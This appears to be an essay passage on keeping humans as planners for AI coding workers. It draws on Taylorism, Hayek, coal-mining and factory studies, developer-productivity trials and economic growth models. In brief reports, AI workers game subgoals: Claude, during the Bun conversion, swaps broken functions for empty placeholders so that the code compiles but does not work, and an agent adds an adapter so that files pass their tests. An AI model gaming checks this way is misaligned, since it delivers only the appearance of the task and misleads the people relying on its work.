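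A human reviewer can measure what share of errors she catches by having someone plant known errors in the work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Automated help has been less successful when there is no definite thing to look for. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors had to reason from written cases to a diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76%, only slightly better than the 74% scored by those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Checking a plan is more like diagnosis than like screening. An engineer can learn from a test that a converted date is an hour off, but not that she chose the wrong library.

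## What Taylorism shows about separating planning from execution

Firms separated planning from execution long before they had AI workers. The best-known advocate of this was Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who rose from labourer to foreman in a steel company's machine shop. As foreman, he reckoned that his men together had ten times his knowledge and skill. They used that knowledge to work slowly. They had agreed on a pace for each machine, about a third of what Taylor considered a good day's work, and drove out newcomers who exceeded it.

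In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) proposed moving this knowledge to the managers. They would study and time the work, find the best method for each job and turn it into written rules. A planning department would use the rules to prepare each man's work at least a day ahead, with instructions on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. He would earn 30% to 100% extra if he succeeded. Taylor thought that planning and doing the work usually called for different types of people, and that nobody could work at a machine and a desk at the same time.

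Human planning with AI workers can be less strict than Taylor's system. An engineer who assigns a batch of files usually leaves the method to the worker, while Taylor wanted to prescribe every movement. The engineer may also keep the planning for safety and accept slower work in return, whereas Taylor claimed that separating planning from execution made work much faster. If Taylor was right, a firm might lose nothing by separating them.

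### The pig-iron story

Taylor's most famous example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where labourers carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank and dropped them into a railway car. A gang of about 75 men averaged 12.5 long tons per man per day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47.5 tons if he carried a load for only 43% of the day and rested at the right moments. His team chose a man he calls Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and had someone with a watch tell him when to lift and when to rest. According to Taylor, Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on the first day and almost never fell short in the next three years. Wages per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents.

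Even if all of this were true, planning couldn't explain the whole gain. Taylor himself says that only about one man in eight was physically able to keep up the new pace, so much of the gain came from replacing the other seven.

Historians have also found that much of the Schmidt story isn't true. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, checked the primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was erroneous. According to Snow's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, Taylor's assistants set their target by having ten fast workers load iron as quickly as they could, which came to more than 75 tons a day, and then taking off an arbitrary 40% for rest. When they tried to replace the daily wage with pay per ton, the men refused, and those who held out lost their jobs. Seven others agreed to the new terms, but only five turned up on the first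 day and three on the second. One of them, Henry Noll, kept going and was at times the only man doing piecework. Taylor based Schmidt on Noll and invented the conversation in which Schmidt takes the job.

Taylor's figures for the whole Bethlehem yard probably understate the cost of planning. He reports that planned work raised output from 16 tons per man per day to 59 and cut the cost of moving a ton from 7.2 cents to 3.3. He says the lower figure includes the tool room and the wages of the foremen, clerks and time-study men. But the labourers' pay of $1.88 a day alone comes to about 3.2 cents a ton. With 140 labourers, that leaves roughly $9 a day for everything else, or at most $17 if we allow for rounding. Either sum seems far too small for the organisation he describes.

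His study of shovelling is a better argument for central planning. Each man at Bethlehem had brought his own shovel and used it for everything, so he might lift 30 pounds of iron ore at a time in the morning and less than 4 pounds of fine coal in the afternoon. Taylor's team found that men moved the most material with loads of about 21 pounds, and the company began supplying a different shovel for each material. A planner who compares many workers can notice what none of them would notice alone. Sumner had a similar advantage when he converted Bun, because he could see a fault in one worker's output and correct the instructions for all of them.

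### Knowledge that exists only where the work is done

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that central planners can't collect some of what people know. He was writing about whole economies, but the argument also applies inside firms, where Taylor assumed that managers could collect whatever the workers knew. Besides general rules, people know what Hayek calls "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, they know that a machine is idle or that there is spare stock to use when a delivery fails. Such facts change daily, and a statistical report loses them because it lumps together things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

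This problem also applies to AI workers because it doesn't depend on the worker being human. The engineer writes her instructions before anyone has opened the thirtieth file, so she can't plan for what is in it. Hayek also stressed that plans need revising only when something changes or differs from what people expected, so the problem is smaller in repetitive work.

Unlike Taylor's labourers, an AI worker can keep a complete record of what it saw, and it has no wage to protect by hiding a faster method. But the engineer doesn't have time to read most of that record, so much of what the worker knows still won't reach her.

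Often, though, the engineer has local knowledge that the AI lacks. She may know that the finance team closes its accounts on Friday, or that an important customer is about to leave, and neither fact may appear in any file. An AI planner would have to get this knowledge from her, which is a reason to keep her involved even apart from safety.

Hayek also thought local knowledge was not enough, because the person on the spot has to fit in with everyone else's plans. His answer was prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. Similarly, an engineer can tell a worker that avoiding a minute of interrupted service is worth two hours of the worker's time. The worker can then choose between a quick release and a careful one without knowing the rest of the plan, much as Dietterich's robot used the values it was given to choose a door. But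 the engineer has to guess her numbers, while market prices come from many people's decisions.

### Losses between layers of management

A plan can also lose something each time one person passes it to another. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the accumulation of such losses limits how large a firm can grow. In his model, each manager directs s people, and only a fraction α of what the manager intends survives at the next level down. With n levels, including the workers at the bottom, useful output is proportional to

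(αs)^(n − 1)

Each new level multiplies the number of workers by s, but reduces each worker's contribution to a fraction α of what it was one level up. If α is 0.9, a worker one level below the planner delivers 90% of what the planner wanted, one three levels below delivers 73%, and one six levels below delivers 53%.

Calvo showed that the conclusion depends on how supervision works. The number of levels limits the size of the firm only if employees know when to expect a check. This reply deals with people who slack when nobody is watching, but it doesn't help with an AI worker that has misunderstood its instructions, because the worker will make the same mistake whether or not it expects a check.

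An engineer who directs her own workers has only one layer below her. If she reaches her limit of four or five workers and the firm puts AI planners between her and 50 more, it adds a layer, and parts of her instructions can get lost on the way down. The loss may be smaller between two AI systems, because one can take over the other's full record, as agents did in Liu's games. Losses are likely to be larger when the work passes back to the engineer.

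### Two coal faces in the same seam

The most detailed evidence on rigid roles comes from British coal mining. Small teams had traditionally done the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the seam. Mechanisation replaced this arrangement with the *longwall* method, in which dozens of men worked along a much longer face in three shifts, and each shift was responsible for part of the work. Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied the results in 1951. According to the summary of their study in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, no team could see the whole task, shifts blamed one another, and managers who could no longer observe everything added layers of supervision.

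In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Bamforth also reported an exception. Miners in a new seam in South Yorkshire had gone back to self-managing groups while using modern methods. They swapped roles and needed little supervision. This showed that the machinery didn't force a firm to divide the work as Taylor recommended.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, later compared two longwall coal faces that used the same cutting technology at neighbouring pits. Fourteen separate groups worked one face, each doing a single task, while one team worked the other, sharing all the tasks and dividing the pay equally.

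| | Separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 38 | 41 |
| Time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | Less than 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the first lost cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

Each group did what its pay rewarded. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal for the next group to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton, and they set the roof supports without much thought for the men who would move them. Work that one group had created for another took up 25% of the time at the coal face. Nobody objected, because the company paid for the extra work too. A group that finished early couldn't start the next task because it belonged to another group.

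This is very close to what we would expect from short-horizon workers. Each group worked on its own subgoal and ignored the effect on later ones, like the AI worker that adds an adapter to make its files pass their tests. An AI worker that finishes at 5:30 p.m. and waits until morning for its next subgoal is in much the same position as a group that finished early. The comparison doesn't extend to absence, or to the strain of bad conditions, which Trist and colleagues thought explained much of the absence.

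The comparison covers only one pair of faces, which differed in pay system as well as division of work. Trist and colleagues claim to have found the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size, and they expect the best conventional faces to do better than the worst self-managed ones. They also compared two self-managed teams at the same pit, one in which the men mostly kept to a single task and one in which they rotated between tasks. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became harder, one-day absences doubled in the single-task team and hardly changed in the rotating team. The small difference in output suggests that shared responsibility mattered more than rotation.

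The managers of the face with separate groups didn't know they had a problem. They had recommended the face to the researchers as a very normal operation, and at first they tried to explain away the results. A firm that has always used human planners may likewise have no idea how much it loses through hand-overs, because it has nothing to compare them with.

The successful team is an awkward model for anyone who wants humans to do the planning for safety reasons. It did well because its members had a stake in what happened later, which short-horizon training deliberately removes. They also took over much of the planning. Their pit manager said, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit". He meant this as praise, but it would worry someone overseeing AI workers.

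### Letting workers improve the method

A firm can keep detailed instructions and still use what its workers know. The management researcher Paul Adler described an example in 1993. General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of conflict and absence rates of about 20%. Two years later it reopened the plant as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, under Toyota's management and with largely the same workers. NUMMI standardised jobs as strictly as Taylor advocated, but the workers themselves timed one another, compared methods and wrote the standard that everyone followed until someone found a better one. By the end of 1986, productivity was more than twice that of the old plant, and absence had fallen to 3% or 4%.

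Toyota changed much else, including job security and supplier relations, so the workers' part in designing the jobs can't explain the whole gain. A 1997 study by the economists Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi allows a closer comparison because the 36 steel finishing lines it covers did much the same work. The lines that combined teams, flexible jobs, training, incentive pay and job security ran for about seven percentage points more of their scheduled time than lines with narrow jobs and close supervision. Introducing one of these practices without the others had little effect. The seven-point difference is probably a better guide to what a typical firm could gain than NUMMI's doubling, though it too reflects a whole package of practices.

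The equivalent of NUMMI's method for AI workers would be to have each worker suggest changes to the written procedure when it finishes a subgoal. The engineer would decide which changes the next workers should follow. She would learn some of what the workers had found out and would still choose every subgoal, but she would have more to read.

Armies have gone further in leaving the method open. Under *mission command*, which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Suppose an officer is ordered to capture a bridge so that the rest of the force can cross by dawn. If the enemy destroys the bridge, the officer knows the purpose and can look for another crossing instead of waiting for new orders. An engineer can likewise tell a worker to convert 40 files "so that we can remove the old library", which gives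 the worker a reason not to add an adapter that still calls that library. OpenAI's team made a similar change with Symphony when it moved from fixed steps to objectives.

Stating the purpose saves waiting time and helps the worker handle circumstances the planner didn't foresee. But it also requires the worker to think about later steps, and a worker that decides the original subgoal no longer makes sense has begun to choose subgoals for itself. Armies can rely on years of shared training to predict how an officer will use this freedom, while an engineer who has just switched to a new model has much less evidence about how it will behave.

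### Who gets the interesting work

Taylor thought little of the workers who would follow his instructions. He wrote that a man suited to handling pig iron should be "so stupid and so phlegmatic" that he resembled an ox, and that an intelligent man would find the monotony unbearable. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, centred his criticism on the separation of planning from execution. He argued that once managers control the planning, they can break skilled jobs into simple pieces for cheaper workers, leaving the knowledge with a small group while everyone else loses skill and interest in the work. Critics replied that many jobs became more skilled during the same period, and that employers often depended too much on workers' cooperation to take planning away from them.

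Much of this cost needn't carry over to AI workers. They don't agree on a slow pace to protect their wages, and a model doesn't lose its debugging skills after a month of converting dates. Taylor's three-year fight with his machinists, in which men broke their machines to discredit him, also has no obvious counterpart.

The people involved may still lose something, even though they do the planning that Taylor reserved for managers. Much of their job is reading other workers' results. An engineer at her limit, spending 5 minutes on each interaction, makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour day, and her workers' finishing times determine when she makes them, so her day may be more like Schmidt's than like that of the supervisor who timed him.

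Early evidence on how such jobs feel is mixed. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, found that people took on a wider range of work but asked their colleagues fewer questions. Some missed writing code, while others found that they had cared mainly about the result. The respondents work for the company that makes the AI, so they may be unusually happy to use it. *Autonomy for whom?*, a study of mines with driverless trucks, similarly found that operators' tasks became more varied but their work more isolated.

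Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how working with AI affects motivation in online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants who did one task with AI help and then a different one alone found the second task more boring than did those who worked alone on both. The tasks were short, and participants collaborated with the AI rather than directing it, so the experiments don't show what happens after a year of planning and checking.

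The loss will affect some workers more than others. Engineers who enjoy writing code may like their jobs much less, though those who enjoy deciding what to build may like theirs more. Beginners could lose the most, because they used to learn by doing the work that AI workers now do. Taylor noted that most foremen had once been first-class workers at their trades, so even his planners had learned by doing the work before they planned it. A firm that hires fewer beginners saves money immediately, but it may not notice a shortage of good planners until years later.

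## How much value human-directed AI has delivered in software work

Software has no unit of output as simple as the tons of pig iron that Taylor counted. A developer with AI help may finish a task sooner, write more code, release more software or make something more valuable, and any of these can happen without the others. Studies of coding tools also differ in how closely people directed the AI and how much work they gave it at a time.

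### From code completion to METR's trial

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, came out in 2022 and suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. The developer decided everything, and each step took seconds. In a 2023 laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues later studied everyday work at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports their combined result as 26.08% more completed tasks across 4,867 developers. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers gained more.

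*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out weaknesses in this kind of evidence. The laboratory task was to write a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Counting completed work can also mislead, because developers with AI may divide the same work into more pieces.

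Becker and colleagues at METR avoided these problems in their own trial by fixing the tasks in advance. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

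When allowed to use AI, most developers worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose how to use AI, or not use it at all. Their workflow was mainly copilot-style.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), but the developers thought AI had made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to:

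| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for the AI and check its output. Waiting took only 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

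The developers' expertise also made AI less useful. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues therefore caution that AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Their trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show whether the developers would have done better by delegating whole tasks.

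### Why the later trial is unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The first results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI had begun to save time. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

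METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

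Missing tasks can greatly affect the result. Suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 6%, but developers hold back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for those. If all tasks are equally long, the true reduction is about 15%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous writer TFD (2026) calculated a 6% speedup for the whole sample. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. TFD estimated a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the data were missing and that the missing half came from tasks and developers with large gains. This estimate is deliberately generous, and it is a guess because nobody knows how the missing tasks would have gone.

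Time was also hard to measure in the trial, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes can't easily say how long the first task took. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### What transcripts and surveys add

A METR researcher tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the colleague spent in the session gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

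METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain. The AI's estimates typically differed from people's by a factor of two or three, and were usually too high. People also used Claude for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, these additional tasks accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who gets four times as much done during four hours of coding, but gains nothing in four hours of meetings, is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

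The person with the largest time savings, a factor of nearly 12, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. He began by writing detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more without him. He was still the planner but set large subgoals, which suggests that people can keep planning and still save a lot of time. But he also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day, and one person's results aren't enough to tell whether his method caused the difference.

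In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though the project hardly needs one.

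Even the answers about value may be too high. The median respondent recalled that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey respondents and the developers in the trial did different work, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents reported gains of at least ten times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unusual.

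### Dividing the task or handing it over

Two 2025 experiments compared ways of directing an AI, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage in giving the AI more independence. Twenty students did programming tasks of the same type with two tools, for up to 40 minutes each. With GitHub Copilot, the student ran the code and managed each step. With OpenHands, a coding agent, the student described the task, and the agent edited files, ran programs and corrected its own mistakes before reporting back.

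| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the time students had to spend but didn't deliver results any sooner. The fan-out formula implies that a student who spends 12.5 of every 27.9 minutes on one agent could direct about 2.2 agents. The students worked on only one task at a time, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". The average times are rough, because the success rates imply only five correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

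People were still useful when the AI worked more independently. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing agents didn't solve by themselves. When a student checked the agent's results and asked for changes, the agent solved more than half of them. Some of this improvement may have come from trying again, since agents don't get the same result every time.

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, found the opposite advantage when they compared two ways of using the same agent. They watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 real problems in projects the developers already knew. Developers who divided the problem into subgoals, and moved on to the next only when they were satisfied with the last, succeeded on 83% of their problems. The success rate was 38% for those who gave the agent the whole problem description and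 asked for a solution.

Dividing the work took an average of 11.0 prompts per problem, compared with 7.0 for handing over the whole problem. But dividing it succeeded more often, so it took only about 13 prompts per problem solved, compared with about 18. By this measure, the person's extra effort was worthwhile.

We can't attribute the whole difference to the subgoals. The developers chose their own approach, and those who divided the work also read more of the existing code and gave the agent more of their own knowledge. Developers who shared such knowledge solved 14 of 22 problems, while those who didn't solved 2 of 7. Kumar and colleagues didn't run significance tests because the sample was small. They told participants to use the AI for everything, so some developers probably kept using it when they would normally have given up and written the code themselves.

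The two experiments are compatible because Chen and colleagues changed what the AI could do, while Kumar and colleagues compared ways of directing the same AI. An agent that runs its own tests saves the person a lot of tedious work. The person can then help further by choosing its subgoals if they know something the agent doesn't. The students had no such advantage because they were working in unfamiliar code, while one Microsoft developer said he could trust the agent with a self-contained problem but had to guide it through one that involved several parts of the project.

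Experienced developers also seem more likely to plan first. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study in which developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages before coding for each additional standard deviation of work experience. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code, perhaps because it was better or because it did what they expected.

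The advantage of small steps may have shrunk since these experiments, because much of it comes from catching mistakes before the AI builds on them, and newer agents can do much longer tasks without failing. Still, participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) who worked on business software in active use usually delegated only small tasks. One said these tasks took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

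Close direction can also take more effort than it saves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers said they worked without an agent when they could do a task faster or more easily themselves, and 38% when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that robotics engineers using an agent didn't complete more tasks, finish sooner or produce software that worked better. A major reason was their inexperience with agents. The gaps in readability and code quality between work done with and without AI narrowed from the first test day to the second, but most of the gap in how well the software worked remained.

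### A large project with one main director

Sumner's conversion of Bun from Zig to Rust shows how much one person can accomplish with very large subgoals. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand, or roughly 750 working days in total. He directed the work through about 50 automated workflows, so by his estimate each one replaced an average of about 15 days of an engineer's work. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices.

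Before the work began, he spent about three hours planning with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other. He had Claude record the results in a guide, which he read himself. He could also rely on an unusually thorough test suite to define success, with more than a million checks on each main operating system. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well before and after the conversion.

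Even so, his AI workers sometimes met a subgoal in a way that would have harmed the next one. When he wanted all the parts of the program to compile, Claude substituted empty placeholders for functions that caused errors, so the program would have compiled but not worked. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

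The project was worth less than three engineers' pay for a year, because Bun's team would never have spent that much on it. Sumner says the team would realistically have kept fixing bugs one by one. Instead, users got a new version that fixed 128 bugs, ran 2% to 5% faster in his tests and took up about 20% less space on Linux and Windows. The conversion also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success.

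### From more code to more software

Software work includes many steps besides writing code, and most of it isn't rewriting a finished program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect on each step for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They distinguish autocomplete, supervised agents that a developer watches and corrects, and autonomous agents that take a whole task and plan the steps themselves. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active a year earlier, before these tools could affect the comparison as much.

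The more finished the product, the smaller the increase was. A *commit* in the table is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a version of the software that people can install:

| Output per week | After adopting all the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
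| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase in releases comes only from autocomplete and supervised agents. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers didn't calculate autonomous agents' effect on releases because those agents can't release software directly.

Each developer's percentage change counts equally in these averages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Less active developers had larger percentage gains, so total output probably grew by less than these averages. The figures for commits are also much higher than the 35–40% gains that Demirer and colleagues attribute to other studies of agents, including one by Suproteem Sarkar.

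Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human work, such as reviewing or testing. Let θ be the percentage by which a step's output grows when the previous step supplies 1% more. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily extra input can make up for a lack of human work. If σ is below 1 and people do no more work than before, even an unlimited supply from the previous step multiplies output by at most

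(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Their data fit a σ of 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code would increase the output of the next step by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, output would slightly more than double. These limits resemble the one in Amdahl's law, but they are too strict because developers can spend the time they save on reviewing and testing.

Extra software releases don't necessarily benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications rose overall after mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The new applications may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The figures also exclude software that companies make for their own use, where AI could have more value.

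### How much of the gain close direction keeps

Autocomplete and supervised agents raised commits by 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought the increase to 180%. As a rough estimate, developers who direct AI closely therefore get 140/180, or about 78%, of the full gain and give up the rest.

Close direction may keep a slightly larger share of the gain in finished software. With autocomplete and supervised agents, commits rose to 2.4 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so releases grew roughly as commits to the power of 0.3. If the same relation holds for the extra commits from autonomous agents, the increase in releases would go from 30% to about 36%. Close direction would then keep about 83% of the gain.

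Human-directed AI may also have delivered a much smaller share of the possible gain. OpenAI's Symphony teams merged six times as many pull requests after agents took over much of the planning. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents brought 65% more pull requests but only 20% more releases. If the OpenAI teams had started with the average gain from supervised tools, and their releases had followed pull requests in the same way, they would have released 2.5 times as much software as without AI. Close human direction would have delivered only about a fifth of that gain.

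The higher estimate is probably too optimistic for current tools. It covers agents from 2025, and even a supervised agent does some of its own planning, so part of the gain doesn't come from human planning. The lower estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it depends on the first three weeks on a few enthusiastic teams being typical and on review never becoming a tighter limit. A reasonable guess is that close human direction keeps half to four fifths of the gain in finished software for most teams. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that it can do better than delegation when the developer knows the project and the agent is unreliable. Close direction may also keep a larger share of the value than of the output, if people use their limited attention for the most important tasks and delegation mainly adds work they would otherwise have skipped.

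How much a team loses also depends on whether it wants to save labour or time. Suppose Sumner had divided the Bun conversion into subgoals that would each take an engineer two hours, and spent 10 minutes on each. The 750 days of work would have become 3,000 subgoals, which would have taken him 500 hours even if none had failed. He would still have saved 5,500 hours compared with doing the work by hand, almost as many as he actually saved. But at 40 hours a week it would have taken him more than 12 weeks, and he actually finished in 11 days.

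## Economic growth and competitive pressure

A firm that takes 12 weeks on a project it could have finished in 11 days may lose little if nobody is waiting for the result. But the losses add up across an economy, and some compound because slower research now leaves later researchers with less to build on. A firm that keeps human planners may also have to compete with firms that don't.

### RAND's two worlds

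Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much faster an economy would grow between 2025 and 2045 if AI could act autonomously. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power. Output Y is

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

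Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. Each agent does the work of ω average people, where ω is between 1 and 10.

AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people. In both worlds, ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

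Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities:

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and in 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

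Much of the 3.6-fold difference comes from a few extreme runs in which Agent World ends up thousands of times larger, which pulls up the average. If each world grew at its mean rate for 20 years, Agent World would end up 2.1 times as large, and at the median rates 1.7 times. The growth gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number, so the runs use values that differ by a factor of 1,000.

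### How much of the gap is assumed

Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the model makes growth in Tool World depend on human population growth, which is less than 1% a year. In Agent World, the workforce can grow as fast as firms add computing power.

Human planners with capable AI workers don't fit either world. Sytsma's tools never do a job themselves, and at best they make a researcher 1.9 times as productive. An engineer directing four AI workers may get far more done than that, but she can't add a fifth worker just by buying another computer.

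We can add human planners to Sytsma's equation by letting the number of AI workers depend on the number of people who direct them. Suppose that by 2045 a third of all workers spend their time directing four AI workers each, and each AI worker does as much work as one person. The economy then has twice as much labour, which raises output by a factor of 2^0.65, or 1.57. Over 20 years, this adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, nearly as much as the median gap of 2.6. This estimate leaves out any gain from faster research, but it also assumes that AI workers can fully replace people in the work they take over.

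Growth would slow again once all these planners had their four workers, unless the number of workers per planner kept rising. So human planning might cost the economy little for 20 years and much more later.

Agent World also assumes that its agents reliably do what people want. Sytsma therefore calculates that Tool World's advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025 to make up for Tool World's lower output. The lower figure is for a very cautious decision-maker, who gives the most weight to runs in which agents bring little benefit. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

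### Growth when some tasks stay human

Other economists think growth would be limited even with autonomous agents, because people would still have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". Their elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. If AI did all the work that now earns a third of national income, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth.

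Suppose people start by doing all tasks, and AI then takes over everything except a fraction h. If the same people go on doing the human tasks at the same rate, output can rise by a factor of at most

h^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the human tasks, the limit is

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the second formula for AI research with unlimited computing power. With σ at 0.3:

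| Share of tasks that stay human | Limit if people don't move | Limit if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

An economy that reserved planning for people could therefore still grow enormously if planning was a small share of the work and most people could learn to do it well. If no one but today's planners could do it well enough, the limit on growth would be much lower.

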